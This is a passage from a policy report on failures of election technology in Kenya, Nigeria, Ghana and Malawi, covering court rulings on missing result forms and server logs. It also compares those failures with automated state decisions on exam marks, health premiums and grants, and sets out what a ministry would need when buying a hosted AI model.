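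### What a hosted AI model would add

These terms would also suit a ministry buying an AI system to assess benefit claims or asylum applications. They would not be enough if the model is hosted on the supplier's computers and the ministry sends it each case over the internet. A biometric kit in a warehouse stays the same until somebody updates it, but a supplier can replace a hosted model overnight, and the ministry may notice only that the decisions have changed.

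Suppose a model assesses 10,000 claims a week and wrongly rejects 2% of them. If a new version wrongly rejects 3%, it will wrongly reject another 100 people's claims a week, even if it is better at most other tasks. The ministry therefore needs advance notice of every change, including changes to the hidden instructions and filters around the model. It should be able to test the new version on a fixed set of past cases and keep the old one if the results are worse.

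The old version also has to remain available for as long as people can appeal. Kenya's regulations required the commission to keep electronic election data for three years. For an AI decision, the equivalent would be to keep the information submitted, the answer, the exact version of the model and a way to run that version again. Running a case again may not produce the same answer, because many models involve some randomness, but repeated runs can show whether the original answer was typical.

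Escrow would have to cover both the software that runs the model and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An auditor would learn very little from reading billions of weights, and much more from running the model on a disputed case and on similar cases with one detail changed. Suppliers of the most valuable models may refuse to deposit their weights anywhere. The ministry could then choose a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own computers, if it has staff who can do so.

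There may also be more than one supplier. A local contractor might sell the ministry a claims system that relies on another company's model. The contractor's promise to give notice of changes then does little to protect the ministry unless the model's owner has made the same promise. Iraq had a similar problem with its counting machines, which Miru had assembled but not manufactured, according to a letter from Iraq's embassy in Seoul.

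## What have courts demanded as proof?

A supplier's secrecy matters most when a losing candidate goes to court, because the election commission and its contractors hold most of the evidence about their own mistakes. Judges have to decide who must produce that evidence and whether a failed machine justifies a new election.

Courts often face disputes about election technology. In Acheampong's dataset, 82 of 120 presidential elections ended up in court. Acheampong counts 59 of 80 petitions, or 74%, as centred on digital tools. These figures reflect what losing candidates complained about, not whether they were right. Nearly every election used digital equipment, so it was bound to come up often. The counts can't show whether the equipment caused more disputes or just gave candidates who would have sued anyway a new ground for suing.

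Six rulings cover most of the legal ground:

| Election | Official lead | Main complaint | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana 2012 | 326,000 | People voted without biometric verification; officials left pink sheets unsigned | Upheld, 2013 |
| Kenya 2017 | 1,441,000 | Missing result forms and closed servers | Annulled, 2017 |
| Malawi 2019 | 159,000 | Officials altered result sheets | Annulled, 2020 |
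| Ghana 2020 | About 500,000 | Errors in the declared totals | Upheld, 2021 |
| Kenya 2022 | 233,000 | Alleged tampering with forms before upload | Upheld, 2022 |
| Nigeria 2023 | 1,810,000 | Presidential forms not uploaded on time | Upheld, 2023 |

Kenya's Supreme Court annulled an election in which the declared winner led by 1.4 million votes and upheld one in which the lead was 233,000, so the size of the lead doesn't explain the outcomes.

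### The forms Kenya could not produce

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017. Three days later the IEBC's chairman declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 8,203,290 votes to 6,762,224. Odinga petitioned the Supreme Court, and on 1 September four of the six judges annulled the election. They gave their reasons later that month in *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017).

The case depended mainly on the polling-station result forms, Forms 34A. Officials add these up to get each constituency's total on Form 34B, then add those totals to get the national result on Form 34C. After the 2013 breakdown, Parliament had amended the Elections Act to require the commission to send presidential results electronically from every polling station, verify them and publish the forms online.

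On the evening before the declaration, the commission said it had more than 40,000 Forms 34A, but its staff could give Odinga's agents only 29,000. Three days after the declaration, its chief executive wrote that he still couldn't supply the rest. The next day the commission admitted that it had no authentic form from 5,015 of the 40,883 polling stations.

The judges estimated that those stations accounted for up to 3.5 million votes. That is almost 700 per station, but the average station had about 380 presidential votes, so 1.9 million is more realistic. Even that is more than Kenyatta's lead.

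The commission's lawyers replied that it had relied on the constituency totals because a Court of Appeal ruling earlier that year barred officials in Nairobi from changing results. They called the figures officials had typed into the kits "mere statistics". Kenyatta's lawyer compared electronic transmission to a matatu, a Kenyan minibus, and argued that only what it carried mattered. The majority answered that the Court of Appeal ruling didn't bar officials in Nairobi from checking the results.

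The commission also blamed poor network coverage at about 11,000 polling stations. It announced the problem two days before the vote, but the judges pointed out that it must have known long before then. In any case, an official could have reached a place with a signal within a few hours.

### Who has to prove what?

Courts generally presume that officials did their job properly until shown otherwise, so the petitioner starts with the burden of proof. Kenya's Supreme Court usually requires more than the ordinary civil standard (that a claim is more likely true than false) but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for accusations of crime and, as it confirmed in *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022), for any claim that the winner missed the required half of the votes.

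Once a petitioner has produced enough evidence to cast serious doubt on the election, the burden shifts to the commission to answer it. The 2017 majority reasoned that the commission held the records, so it had to show that it had followed the law. This seems fair, because a candidate can't prove what is on a form that only the commission has.

Kenyan judges have treated gaps between vote totals differently depending on whether there was an explanation. In 2017, about 459,000 more people voted for president than for governor, although voters received both ballot papers together. The electoral commission had no satisfactory explanation, and the judges held this against it. In 2022, the petitioners alleged that a gap of the same kind, 33,208 votes, came from stuffed ballot boxes. The judges noted that prisoners and Kenyans abroad vote only for president, and they dismissed the allegation as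 unproven.

Ghana's Supreme Court was much less willing to shift the burden of proof. After the 2020 election, former president John Mahama argued that the commission's chair, Jean Mensa, had announced faulty totals and that nobody had won more than half the votes. The court refused to let him put written questions to the commission, inspect its documents, or compel Mensa to testify. In March 2021 it dismissed the petition for lack of evidence.

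Mahama's case had a serious weakness because he offered no alternative figures to show that the winner had fallen short of a majority. But a rule that puts the whole burden of proof on the petitioner is hard to defend when the court also denies him the documents.

### The order to open the servers

Odinga alleged in 2017 that someone had broken into the commission's system and altered the results, and he asked to see the servers. The commission objected that access would endanger its data, so the Supreme Court of Kenya allowed the parties to read and copy records but not change anything. The court's registrar supervised the access, with two university IT lecturers as experts.

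The commission provided some of the material but withheld or replaced several items:

- It refused to disclose the settings of its internal firewalls.
- It supplied uncertified papers in place of certified proof of penetration tests.
- It gave the locations of polling stations when the court had asked for the location of each kit.
- It left out the list of connections through which its technical partners' software exchanged data with its own.
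- It handed over log-in records on a hard disk and would not disclose where they came from.

The hard disk did the most damage to the commission's case. Logs can show who entered a system and when, but whoever holds a copy can edit it before handing it over. The experts agreed with Odinga's side that the commission should have let everybody view the logs on the servers, or at least extracted them in front of his agents.

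The judges drew an adverse inference, meaning they held the refusal against the party that refused. They accepted that either an intruder had interfered with the data, officials had done so, or the commission had bungled the transmission and couldn't verify its own results.

This finding is much weaker than one of hacking. The third possibility is incompetence, and the judges found no evidence of a crime by any commissioner or of misconduct by Kenyatta. They also had no evidence of problems with voter registration, voting or the count at polling stations. The public never learned which of the three explanations was true.

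Some penalty for withholding evidence was still necessary, because otherwise a commission with damaging logs would always do better to withhold them. The court was partly to blame for the rush, because it made the order on 28 August, ten days after Odinga filed his petition. The commission opened partial live access, without the logs, at about 3:50 p.m. on 29 August, and the hearing ended that night. The lack of time could explain why the commission did not provide a certificate, but it could not explain why the commission refused to say where a hard disk came from.

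The paper forms raised doubts too. Of 291 constituency forms, 56 had no watermark, 31 had no serial number and five lacked the returning officer's signature. A director of the commission had sworn that all the forms had these security features, but its lawyer then argued that the law didn't require them. The commission also handed over 41,451 Forms 34A, 568 more than there were polling stations, and some appeared to be duplicates.

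A missing watermark doesn't make the votes on a form wrong, and the commission's lawyer argued that Odinga hadn't challenged any of the figures. The majority was also careless with its own numbers, describing the 189 forms with a blank "hand over" section as constituency forms in one paragraph and polling-station forms in another. The defects are therefore poor evidence of forgery, though better evidence that the commission couldn't vouch for its own paperwork.

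### Why Kenya's system passed in 2022

Five years later Odinga lost again, this time to William Ruto, and again went to court. On 30 August 2022 the Supreme Court of Kenya granted part of what the petitioners wanted: supervised inspection of the technology and a recount in specified polling stations. The registrar reported back on 1 September, about 48 hours later. The differences from 2017 were large:

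| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Result forms | The commission couldn't supply them all after the declaration | The originals examined matched the public portal |
| Servers | Partial access on the last afternoon | Supervised access throughout the exercise |
| Log-ins and users | Copied logs of unknown origin | A list of system users and their levels of access |
| Refused | Logs, firewall settings and other items | Names of the people who held administrators' passwords |
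| Judges | Four to two for annulment | Unanimous for upholding the result |

The commission said that naming the password holders would put them in danger. The judges found this understandable, and they were probably right, given how tense the election was. But an inspector who finds a suspicious log-in will want to know whose it was, so the court could have let the experts see the names in confidence.

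The petitioners claimed that somebody had intercepted about 11,000 forms and altered them before they reached the portal. If so, nearly a quarter of the 46,231 polling stations would have had a false form, and a random sample of 20 forms would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of missing them all. The stations in the court's order weren't a random sample, but the petitioners had a strong incentive to name those they found suspicious.

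A small sample is much less likely to catch a small fraud than a large one. Ruto had only about 70,000 votes more than he needed to avoid a second round. Somebody could have produced that margin by moving 100 votes to him on each of 700 forms, and a random sample of 20 forms would include none of the altered ones about three times in four. The portal made up for this weakness because any party could compare the published forms with its agents' copies.

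Odinga's side did present some copies of forms, but these matched neither the originals nor the portal. Two of his lawyers swore that party agents had given them the copies, but no agent swore to this. Another witness repeated a self-confessed hacker's claim that his team had also changed results for governors, but the commission didn't transmit those results electronically the way it did the presidential ones.

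One of the court's arguments was weak. The judges reasoned that a forger would need to know each station's turnout before adding votes for a candidate. But a forger can work out the turnout from the form, or move votes from one candidate to another without changing the total. The match between the original forms and the copies on the portal was far better evidence.

The judges also accepted that machines sometimes fail. The court counted 235 polling stations where the kits had broken down, but officials there had checked 86,889 people by hand and let them vote. Because this fallback worked, the breakdowns gave the petitioners little ground for complaint.

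In the dispute over the voter register, the burden of proof shifted to the commission, which met it. The petitioners relied on KPMG's audit, which they said had found voters moved to other polling stations without their knowledge, and 14 user accounts that could update voters' details despite having no connection to registration. The judges decided that the commission had to answer these claims. The commission replied that it had reversed the questionable transfers, suspended five employees and referred the matter to prosecutors, and this satisfied the court. But it had put the audit report on its website only a week before the election, so outsiders had little time to check the corrections.

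Four of the seven commissioners disowned the result shortly before the chairman declared it. The judges refused to annul an election over a "last-minute boardroom rupture" when the four had offered no evidence that the figures were wrong.

The judges recommended that the commission keep its election servers separate from its office servers, so that experts can copy the election servers for a court without exposing unrelated data. They also recommended that only commission staff normally have access to the result servers during an election. They asked for more than 14 days to decide a presidential petition, as the 2017 majority had.

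### Must the fault have changed the result?

Under Kenya's Elections Act, a court cannot annul an election over a breach of electoral law if the election still followed the principles of the Constitution and electoral law, or if the breach did not affect the result. The four judges in the 2017 majority concluded that a petitioner therefore needs to prove either a substantial breach of those principles or an effect on the result, not both.

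Read literally, the "or" has the opposite effect. If either condition is enough to save an election, a petitioner has to defeat both:

| Were the principles substantially broken? | Did the fault change the result? | Literal reading | The majority's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Annul | Annul |
| Yes | No | Uphold | Annul |
| No | Yes | Uphold | Annul |
| No | No | Uphold | Uphold |

The majority had better arguments than the one about grammar. The literal reading would uphold an election even if a small mistake had put the wrong person in office, as in the third row, and Parliament is very unlikely to have wanted that. The Constitution also requires elections to be verifiable, and an ordinary Act can't excuse a breach of it. The judges cited the 1974 English case *Morgan v. Simpson*, in which Lord Denning had reached the same rule from a law that used "and". They thought he had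 done so despite the "and", but the word supported his reading.

The judges stressed that trivial mistakes aren't enough to overturn an election. They compared the kind of election they had in mind to a sham. The comparison is odd because, by their own account, millions of people had queued peacefully and officials had counted the votes properly. They objected to what happened to the results afterwards.

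Malawi's courts took a similar view in a case that had little to do with computers. After the May 2019 election, President Peter Mutharika had 38.6% of the vote and Lazarus Chakwera had 35.4%. Officials had changed figures on many result sheets, often with correction fluid, and the election commission had accepted the altered sheets. In February 2020 the High Court, sitting as a constitutional court, annulled the election, and the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the decision in May. The judges held that the quality of the process matters as well as the numbers.

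Some of the changes may have been honest corrections of arithmetic errors, but nobody can check because correction fluid covers the original figures. If the courts had required proof that the alterations changed the winner, the officials who hid those figures would have made that proof impossible.

In 2013, by contrast, a majority of Ghana's Supreme Court dismissed a petition from Nana Akufo-Addo, who had narrowly lost the 2012 election, to throw out the votes from thousands of polling stations. He alleged that officials at some stations had let people vote without biometric verification, and that presiding officers at others had not signed the results form, known as the pink sheet. Kenya's Attorney General later cited the ruling before Kenya's Supreme Court to argue that breaches without a corrupt motive should not void an election that was real and broadly followed the law.

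A good argument for that result is that voters can't make an official sign a form, so cancelling their votes would punish them for the official's mistake. The argument is weaker when officials skip the identity check, because some of the votes may be invalid and a count of the ballots can't reveal which.

### Was the technology part of the law?

In Kenya, an Act of Parliament required officials to transmit results electronically. Nigeria's Electoral Act of 2022 instead required presiding officers to transfer results in a manner that INEC prescribed. INEC's regulations and guidelines prescribed an upload to its public portal, and INEC promised voters that this would happen.

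After the presidential uploads failed in February 2023, the losing candidates Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi asked the courts to annul Bola Tinubu's victory. The Supreme Court dismissed their appeals in October. It held that the portal let the public view results but was not part of collation. It also held that the failure to upload was not a ground for annulment, because the duty to upload came from the guidelines, not the Act. The petitioners would also have had to prove that the failure substantially affected the result.

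This reading of the Act is defensible, but it means INEC could gain public confidence by promising uploads and face no legal penalty when they failed. An unenforceable guideline also gives the commission's engineers less reason to test for a missing folder. The 2026 law still accepts paper as a fallback, so a future court could easily reach the same result.

Nigeria's judges also had to decide whether INEC could reset its biometric kits, which held evidence about the presidential election but which it needed for state elections in March. The Court of Appeal allowed INEC to reset them after copying the data to a server, and INEC postponed the state elections by a week to make time for this. This was a sensible compromise if somebody outside INEC could confirm the copies were complete. Otherwise, the copies would have the same weakness as Kenya's hard disk.

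The two judges who dissented in Kenya in 2017 would probably have agreed with Nigeria's Supreme Court. The Supreme Court of Kenya's *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017) summarizes their reasons. Justice Jackton Ojwang argued that the law made the election mainly manual and only partly electronic, and that there was hardly any conclusive evidence to justify annulling it. The dissenters also relied on the count at the polling station, which party agents had accepted and nobody had seriously challenged. They asked how a fault in sending those results could override the choice voters had already made.

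A fault in transmitting the results couldn't have changed the outcome if the national total was the correct sum of the polling-station results, but the transmitted forms were supposed to let people check that sum. The dissenters could reasonably say that Odinga's own agents had copies of the forms, and that he should have produced them where the figures were wrong. The majority could just as reasonably reply that checking the sum was the commission's job.

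### Broken promises and lost votes

One side holds that an election commission that promises a verifiable result but can't deliver one hasn't shown who won. The majority on Kenya's Supreme Court compared an election to school mathematics, where pupils have to show their working as well as the answer. The other side holds that voters shouldn't lose valid votes because a machine failed. An annulment cancels every vote in the country, including those from polling stations where everything worked.

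A new election may not settle the matter either. Odinga boycotted Kenya's repeat election in October 2017, and Kenyatta won with 98% of the vote. Malawi's repeat election in June 2020 went better, and Chakwera won with about 59%. His win doesn't prove the first result was false, because by then he had allied with the third-placed candidate.

If judges will annul an election because the commission can't produce its records, election officials have a strong reason to keep their logs and to wait for missing forms before declaring a winner. Kenya's commission was much better prepared for inspection in 2022 than in 2017. The 2017 annulment probably contributed, though the commission also had a new supplier and five more years of practice.

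The same rule can also encourage bad behaviour. A losing party may spend its time looking for unsigned forms, and a commission may try to keep its promises out of the law so that courts can't enforce them. Worse, a government that expects to lose could sabotage the transmission to force a new election.

Requiring proof that a fault changed the result removes much of the reward for sabotage and protects a commission from the consequences of an honest breakdown. But it also gives officials a reason to keep poor records, and to get rid of the original of a form they have altered, because the fewer records there are, the harder it is to prove that the result was wrong.

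Courts have options between these two rules. Namibia's Supreme Court declared in 2020 that voting machines without a paper trail were unlawful, but left the election result in place. A court could also require the commission to prove the result wherever its records are missing, and annul the election only if the unproven votes could have decided it.

Kenya's commission would have struggled to pass such a test. At the average number of votes per station, the 5,015 stations without authentic forms would account for 1.9 million votes, and Kenyatta could have lost his lead if a court had discarded them all. Nigeria's result would have been safer. At the national average, the 9,403 polling units that never had a presidential form on the portal would account for about 1.3 million votes. Even if all of those votes had gone to Tinubu and a court had discarded them, he would still have led by about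 500,000.

These are worst cases, since no candidate wins every vote at thousands of stations, and a judge could make a more realistic estimate using results from neighbouring stations. The test also can't detect a false figure on a form that looks genuine. Its result depends on when the judges count the missing records. Many of Nigeria's forms were still absent from the portal when INEC declared the winner, and Kenya's commission eventually handed over more forms than it had polling stations. A court would therefore need a deadline for producing the forms and a way to tell originals from replacements written later.

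## Do the same failures appear when states automate other decisions?

A losing presidential candidate in Kenya who challenges the result gets a ruling within 14 days. Someone given a wrong exam mark, health premium or benefit decision usually waits much longer, and may never learn that others had the same problem. Even so, there is enough evidence to compare three African systems with the election failures: Nigeria's university entrance examination, Kenya's health insurance premiums and a South African grant for people with almost no income.

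The exam board marked multiple-choice answers, the health authority used a statistical formula, and the grant agency compared people's bank deposits with a fixed limit. None of the three used a language model like the one behind ChatGPT.

### The exam servers that missed an update

Nearly two million Nigerians took the 2025 entrance examination on computers in 882 centres. The Joint Admissions and Matriculation Board (JAMB) runs it with two contractors, each serving part of the country. In *Man Proposes, God Disposes* (2025), the board's registrar, Is-haq Oloyede, describes in detail what went wrong.

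JAMB wanted the software to shuffle the answer options so that candidates couldn't copy from each other. After a mock exam, JAMB found that one contractor's system wasn't doing this and had it changed. On the second day of the real exam, Friday 25 April, JAMB discovered another fault in the same system. Engineers prepared a fix, tested it over the weekend and applied it just after midnight on Tuesday. The exams after that had no problems.

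But the contractor also had to correct the results of people who had already sat the exam. Its technicians were supposed to update the server in each centre and upload the answers again, but they missed some servers. TechCabal's *Inside the server glitch behind JAMB's scrambled UTME score* (2025) reports that these servers still had the old marking software, which marked shuffled questions incorrectly. For example, if the right answer is option B in the master copy but option D on a candidate's screen, the old software counts only B as correct, so a candidate who picks D gets no marks for the question.

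The fault affected 379,997 candidates in 157 centres, all in Lagos and the south-east. They were 19% of everyone who got a result.

JAMB published the results on 9 May without noticing the fault. It had compared the national figures with earlier years, and they looked ordinary, with 21.5% of candidates scoring 200 or more, against 24% in 2024. The drop was much larger in the affected areas. If everyone else did as well as in 2024, only about 12% of the affected candidates reached 200, half the usual share. Comparing each centre with its own past results would probably have exposed the fault before publication.

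The public noticed the problem instead. After three days of complaints, JAMB called in outside experts and some of its loudest critics, who traced the fault within 24 hours. On 14 May Oloyede apologised and accepted responsibility, including for the contractor's negligence. Resits began two days later, and by 19 May only 16,663 candidates still had to sit, according to JAMB (2025). Re-marking the original answers would have been kinder than a resit at two days' notice in the middle of school-leaving exams, but it would have required a reliable record of what each candidate had seen on screen.

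This largely repeats Uganda's log-in failure. In both cases a central team had to get the right data onto many machines, and nobody confirmed that every machine had it. Oloyede says JAMB tested its system repeatedly before the exam. Alex Onyia, an education technology entrepreneur quoted by TechCabal, says the engineers skipped their internal testing procedures. Both could be right, since testing an update doesn't show that technicians have installed it everywhere.

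JAMB's failure was new in that its servers appeared to work. They returned believable scores, whereas INEC's portal had returned an error message in 2023. JAMB also explained its failure sooner, five days after publishing the results, while INEC took a year.

### Kenya's estimate of what a family can afford

Informal workers could choose whether to join Kenya's old health insurer, which charged them a flat monthly fee. Its replacement, the Social Health Authority (SHA), requires them to join and pay 2.75% of household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. More than 80% of Kenyan workers are in the informal sector and have no payslip, so SHA has to estimate what they earn.

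Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative newsroom, describes volunteers asking families roughly 30 questions, after which "a number comes back". The questions cover things like the walls of the house, the toilet and whether anyone owns a bicycle.

The method is called proxy means testing, and economists at the World Bank helped develop it in the 1990s. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, worked with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian to reconstruct Kenya's version. SHA started from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households that recorded both their living conditions and their consumption, meaning the value of the goods and services they used. A linear regression then found the weights that best predict consumption per person from 43 characteristics:

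log(consumption) = *a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₃*x*₄₃

Each *x* is a number describing the household, such as how many rooms it has, or 1 if it owns a fridge and 0 if it doesn't. Each *w* is the weight for that number. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of consumption, each weighted number multiplies the estimate. If a fridge had a weight of 0.2 (an invented figure), owning one would raise a family's estimated consumption by 22%. Towns and rural areas have separate sets of weights, which SHA has not disclosed.

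Lighthouse Reports estimated the weights from four-fifths of the survey and tested them on the rest. The reconstructed model explained 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and underestimated it for more than 60% of the richest.

No programmer made a mistake here. When the facts in a regression explain only part of the differences between families, its estimates bunch towards the average. On the logarithmic scale, a rural household's estimate is typically only 46% as far from the average as its true consumption. If the two percentages refer to that scale, the premiums come out roughly like this, before the 300-shilling minimum:

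| Household's true consumption | Rural premium | Urban premium |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the typical level | 2.1 times too high | 1.6 times too high |
| Half the typical level | 1.5 times too high | 1.3 times too high |
| Typical | About right | About right |
| Twice the typical level | 31% too low | 21% too low |
| Four times the typical level | 53% too low | 38% too low |

Individual families can fare worse. Lighthouse Reports found an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who sometimes skip meals. The model would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and the farmer once spent a year at vocational school.

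A better algorithm would help only a little. Two families can have the same roof, toilet and radio but very different incomes, and no formula can tell them apart from those facts alone. A better algorithm also wouldn't help the poorest people who live alone, because the minimum premium takes 7.6% of a single person's consumption at the rural poverty line of 3,947 shillings a month, however accurate the estimate.

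Just before the launch in 2024, IDinsight, a consultancy hired by SHA, warned it that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and that the survey data was out of date. IDinsight seems to have been right about the problem, but Lighthouse Reports also tested the consultancy's recommended changes and found that they reduced the share of low-income households in the correct band from 54% to 47%.

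The journalists did not publish until May 2026, about 19 months after the launch. SHA ignored an August 2025 request for the formula and answered only in November, after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to respond. The reconstruction may differ from the real model if SHA made undisclosed adjustments. It also assumes that families registering with SHA answer as accurately as they did in the survey.

People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored expose over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) reports that SHA defended the method in a public statement on 6 May 2026. SHA does not appear to have announced any recalculation. Its best argument is that the old system was less fair. According to Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, some informal workers used to pay up to 5% of their income while high earners paid as little as 0.17%.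 A flat fee charges every family as if it had an average income, whereas the model's estimates are at least somewhat closer to what families earn. The model may well be fairer than the old fee while still overcharging most of the poorest families, but those families could decline to pay the old fee.

In August 2026 SHA had 32.2 million members, but only 5 million were paying, according to Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*. Wrong estimates may be one reason so few pay. Some members may also have no money, or not want to pay while they are healthy. President William Ruto told parliament in November that membership had reached 33.7 million, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026).

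Kenya's model fails differently from most election equipment because its software worked as designed, so no rehearsal or server check would have revealed a fault. The nearest parallel is Congo's attempt to find under-age voters from their photographs, where the state also used software to guess a fact about people that it did not have.

### South Africa's monthly bank check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to about eight million adults. To qualify, a person must have an income of no more than 624 rand a month.

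The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs two automated checks. One searches government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, for signs that an applicant has other support. The other uses information from the applicant's bank to check how much money came in that month. The state contracts commercial banks to do this, according to May (2026) in *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system*.

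The bank check counts all deposits, whatever they were for. If a man earns 700 rand from a week's work and sends 650 of it to his mother, both are over the limit, although they have only 700 rand between them.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down both checks. The judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), records that both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. They still listed people long after they had stopped studying or claiming. The state argued that applicants should get the entries corrected. Judge Leonard Twala called this argument absurd, since the databases belong to the government. He also noted that SASSA's own reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument.

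The number of people wrongly refused is uncertain. The judgment quotes a 2021 report by university researchers and Treasury staff, who estimated it at 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. They made this estimate before the regulations at issue existed, inferring it from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the applicants now cite an error rate of 33% and say that 99% of appeals fail.

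That second figure is weak evidence that the original decisions were good, because the regulations barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal. Someone disqualified by an old student-aid record couldn't add a letter from the university, so the appeal was likely to repeat the mistake.

Twala ordered the state to accept new evidence and in-person applications, and to count only regular payments as income. He also found that the state had kept the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury denied this and said it needed safeguards against fraud. Twala agreed that some safeguards were necessary but said that these were not.

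None of this is settled. GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Twala himself allowed the state to appeal because the case was so complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026) reports that the court still hadn't ruled three months later.

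The outdated databases cause a failure also seen in elections, where Kenyan citizens can lose their place on the voter roll because an old record lists them as refugees. The bank check is a different kind of mistake, because the deposits may be recorded accurately and still measure the wrong thing.

In allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues that the case shows what could happen with AI, including decisions whose reasoning nobody can see. The warning about online-only appeals carries over well. The point about opacity fits less well, because a bad bank rule excluded people, and that rule was simple enough to explain in one sentence.

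### AI inside election commissions

Election commissions already depend on machine learning. Modern face matchers are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. Many fingerprint matchers also contain trained components, and so does software that estimates age from faces, such as Congo's.

In May 2025, INEC announced that it was creating an artificial intelligence division within its technology department. Its plans include automatically checking paper result forms against uploaded figures, a use described in the Arizona State University account.

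Using software to flag mismatches is fairly safe if it does nothing more and a person then looks at the form. A chatbot that tells voters where to vote is probably riskier, though it may sound safer, because a wrong answer could keep somebody from voting and the commission might never find out.

### Wrong answers that look right

A language model's failure can be harder to notice than that of a biometric kit that won't start, which everybody in the queue can see, because the model may produce a fluent answer even when it lacks the information it needs.

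Suppose that 500 of 10,000 benefit claims lack a payslip that the model needs. If the model guessed the missing information in half of those cases (an invented rate), 250 people would get a decision made without the necessary evidence, and the other 250 would get a request for the payslip.

Software can fail silently without AI, as JAMB's marking software did and as software does when it deletes a genuine voter as a duplicate. With AI, a ministry can now also automate decisions that used to require an official to read a letter, so more of its mistakes will be wrong answers that look plausible.

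Somaliland's election commission dealt with this by planting known duplicates in its trial data. A ministry could likewise plant invented claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Some should be incomplete, to test whether the model requests the missing document or makes something up.

### An applicant has no party agents

Ballots can be recounted, and two honest counters should get the same number. Rival parties also have strong reason to check. A benefit decision often leaves nothing comparable to recount. In South Africa, the two sides disagreed about what "income" meant, and a judge had to decide.

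The applicant also sees only the decision in her own case, so she can't tell whether she has been unlucky or whether the same rule has refused many others. This probably explains much of the difference in how quickly the three failures came to light. Nigerian schools and parents could compare hundreds of exam scores, and they forced an explanation within days. South Africa's applicants needed a think tank and a campaign group, which went to court in July 2023 and are still waiting for a final answer. In Kenya, exposing the failure took journalists with statistical training and an order from the Ombudsman.

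Small errors also matter more in welfare than in elections. If clerks make a few hundred random mistakes while adding up millions of votes, the mistakes will partly cancel out and the right candidate will usually still win. Mistakes in health insurance charges don't cancel out for the people who pay them, because the farmer in Murang'a who pays too much gets no relief when a rich family pays too little.

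### Room to practise

Welfare agencies do have one big advantage over election commissions because they can test new software for months before relying on it. A presidential election happens once every few years, on a day when everything has to work. An agency can run the software alongside its existing process, compare the two sets of decisions and act only on those from the existing process. Kenya could have tried its formula in one county and visited a few hundred families to see how far off it was before sending anyone a bill.

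Repeating a decision also makes each person more likely to be affected by an error at some point. SASSA checks its recipients every month. If each check wrongly disqualified 1% of eligible people, 80,000 out of eight million recipients would lose a payment every month. If the errors were independent, about 11% would lose at least one payment in a year.

A pilot is also a less reliable guide to a hosted AI model than to a biometric kit, because the supplier may replace the model before the national launch. The ministry would then be using a model it had not piloted. JAMB ended up running two versions of its marking software at once even without an outside AI supplier.

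### Would an official do better?

The case for automation is that people also make mistakes, especially when they are tired and have too many files. Some of Kenya's returning officers in 2007 had never shown that they could add numbers correctly, and Congo's reviewers had to rush through suspicious voter records.

The South African government's lawyer made this argument at the appeal hearing, saying that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" because about 15 million people are on the system (Damons, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, 2026). The arithmetic supports him if officials have to check everyone. At ten minutes per person and 150 working hours per official each month, the checks would take almost 17,000 officials.

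But officials could check by hand only the cases where people object. About 6.5 million people on the system don't receive the grant. If 5% of them objected in a given month, about 360 officials could review all the objections, spending ten minutes on each. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), argue that the lack of human review causes the wrongful refusals, because the automated checks miss how informal livelihoods work. An official who saw the mother's bank statement could ask her about the 650 rand.

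A good language model might also be able to read the payment reference, detect that the money came from a relative and request an explanation, which the present rule does not do. The failures in Kenya and South Africa are therefore weak evidence against modern AI, but better evidence against giving any system too little information about the people it assesses.

A ministry could run a fairly simple experiment to find out whether AI decides applications better than its officials do. It would draw a random sample of recent applications and send investigators to establish the facts of each one through home visits and documents. The model and a group of ordinary officials working at their normal speed would each decide the same cases without seeing the investigators' findings. A second group of officials would decide them with the model's help, because many agencies would use it that way.

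Suppose the sample included 2,000 eligible people, and officials wrongly refused 8% of them while the model wrongly refused 5%. The margin of error on that three-point difference would be about one and a half points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The ministry would also have to count wrongful approvals, because a model can avoid refusing eligible people by approving everyone. It should compare error rates for different groups too, because officials' mistakes tend to be scattered, while a model may make the same mistake about everybody in the same position, such as the poor Kenyan families who have electricity.

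Even this experiment would miss people who never applied. When South Africa tightened its rules in April 2022 and accepted only electronic applications, the number of applicants fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million in a month. Some of the people who stopped applying no longer qualified under the lower income limit. Others may have qualified but had no smartphone. A sample drawn from the applications would not include them, so the investigators would have to look for them where they live.

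## What records let an outsider check the outcome?

In 2022 Kenya's Supreme Court could test a claim of mass forgery in about 48 hours because officials had kept the paper result forms and could compare them with the copies on the public portal. A Kenyan family that suspects its health premium is too high has no such original record to check. Election researchers have spent two decades working out which records make such checks possible, mostly for American voting machines.

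### Software independence

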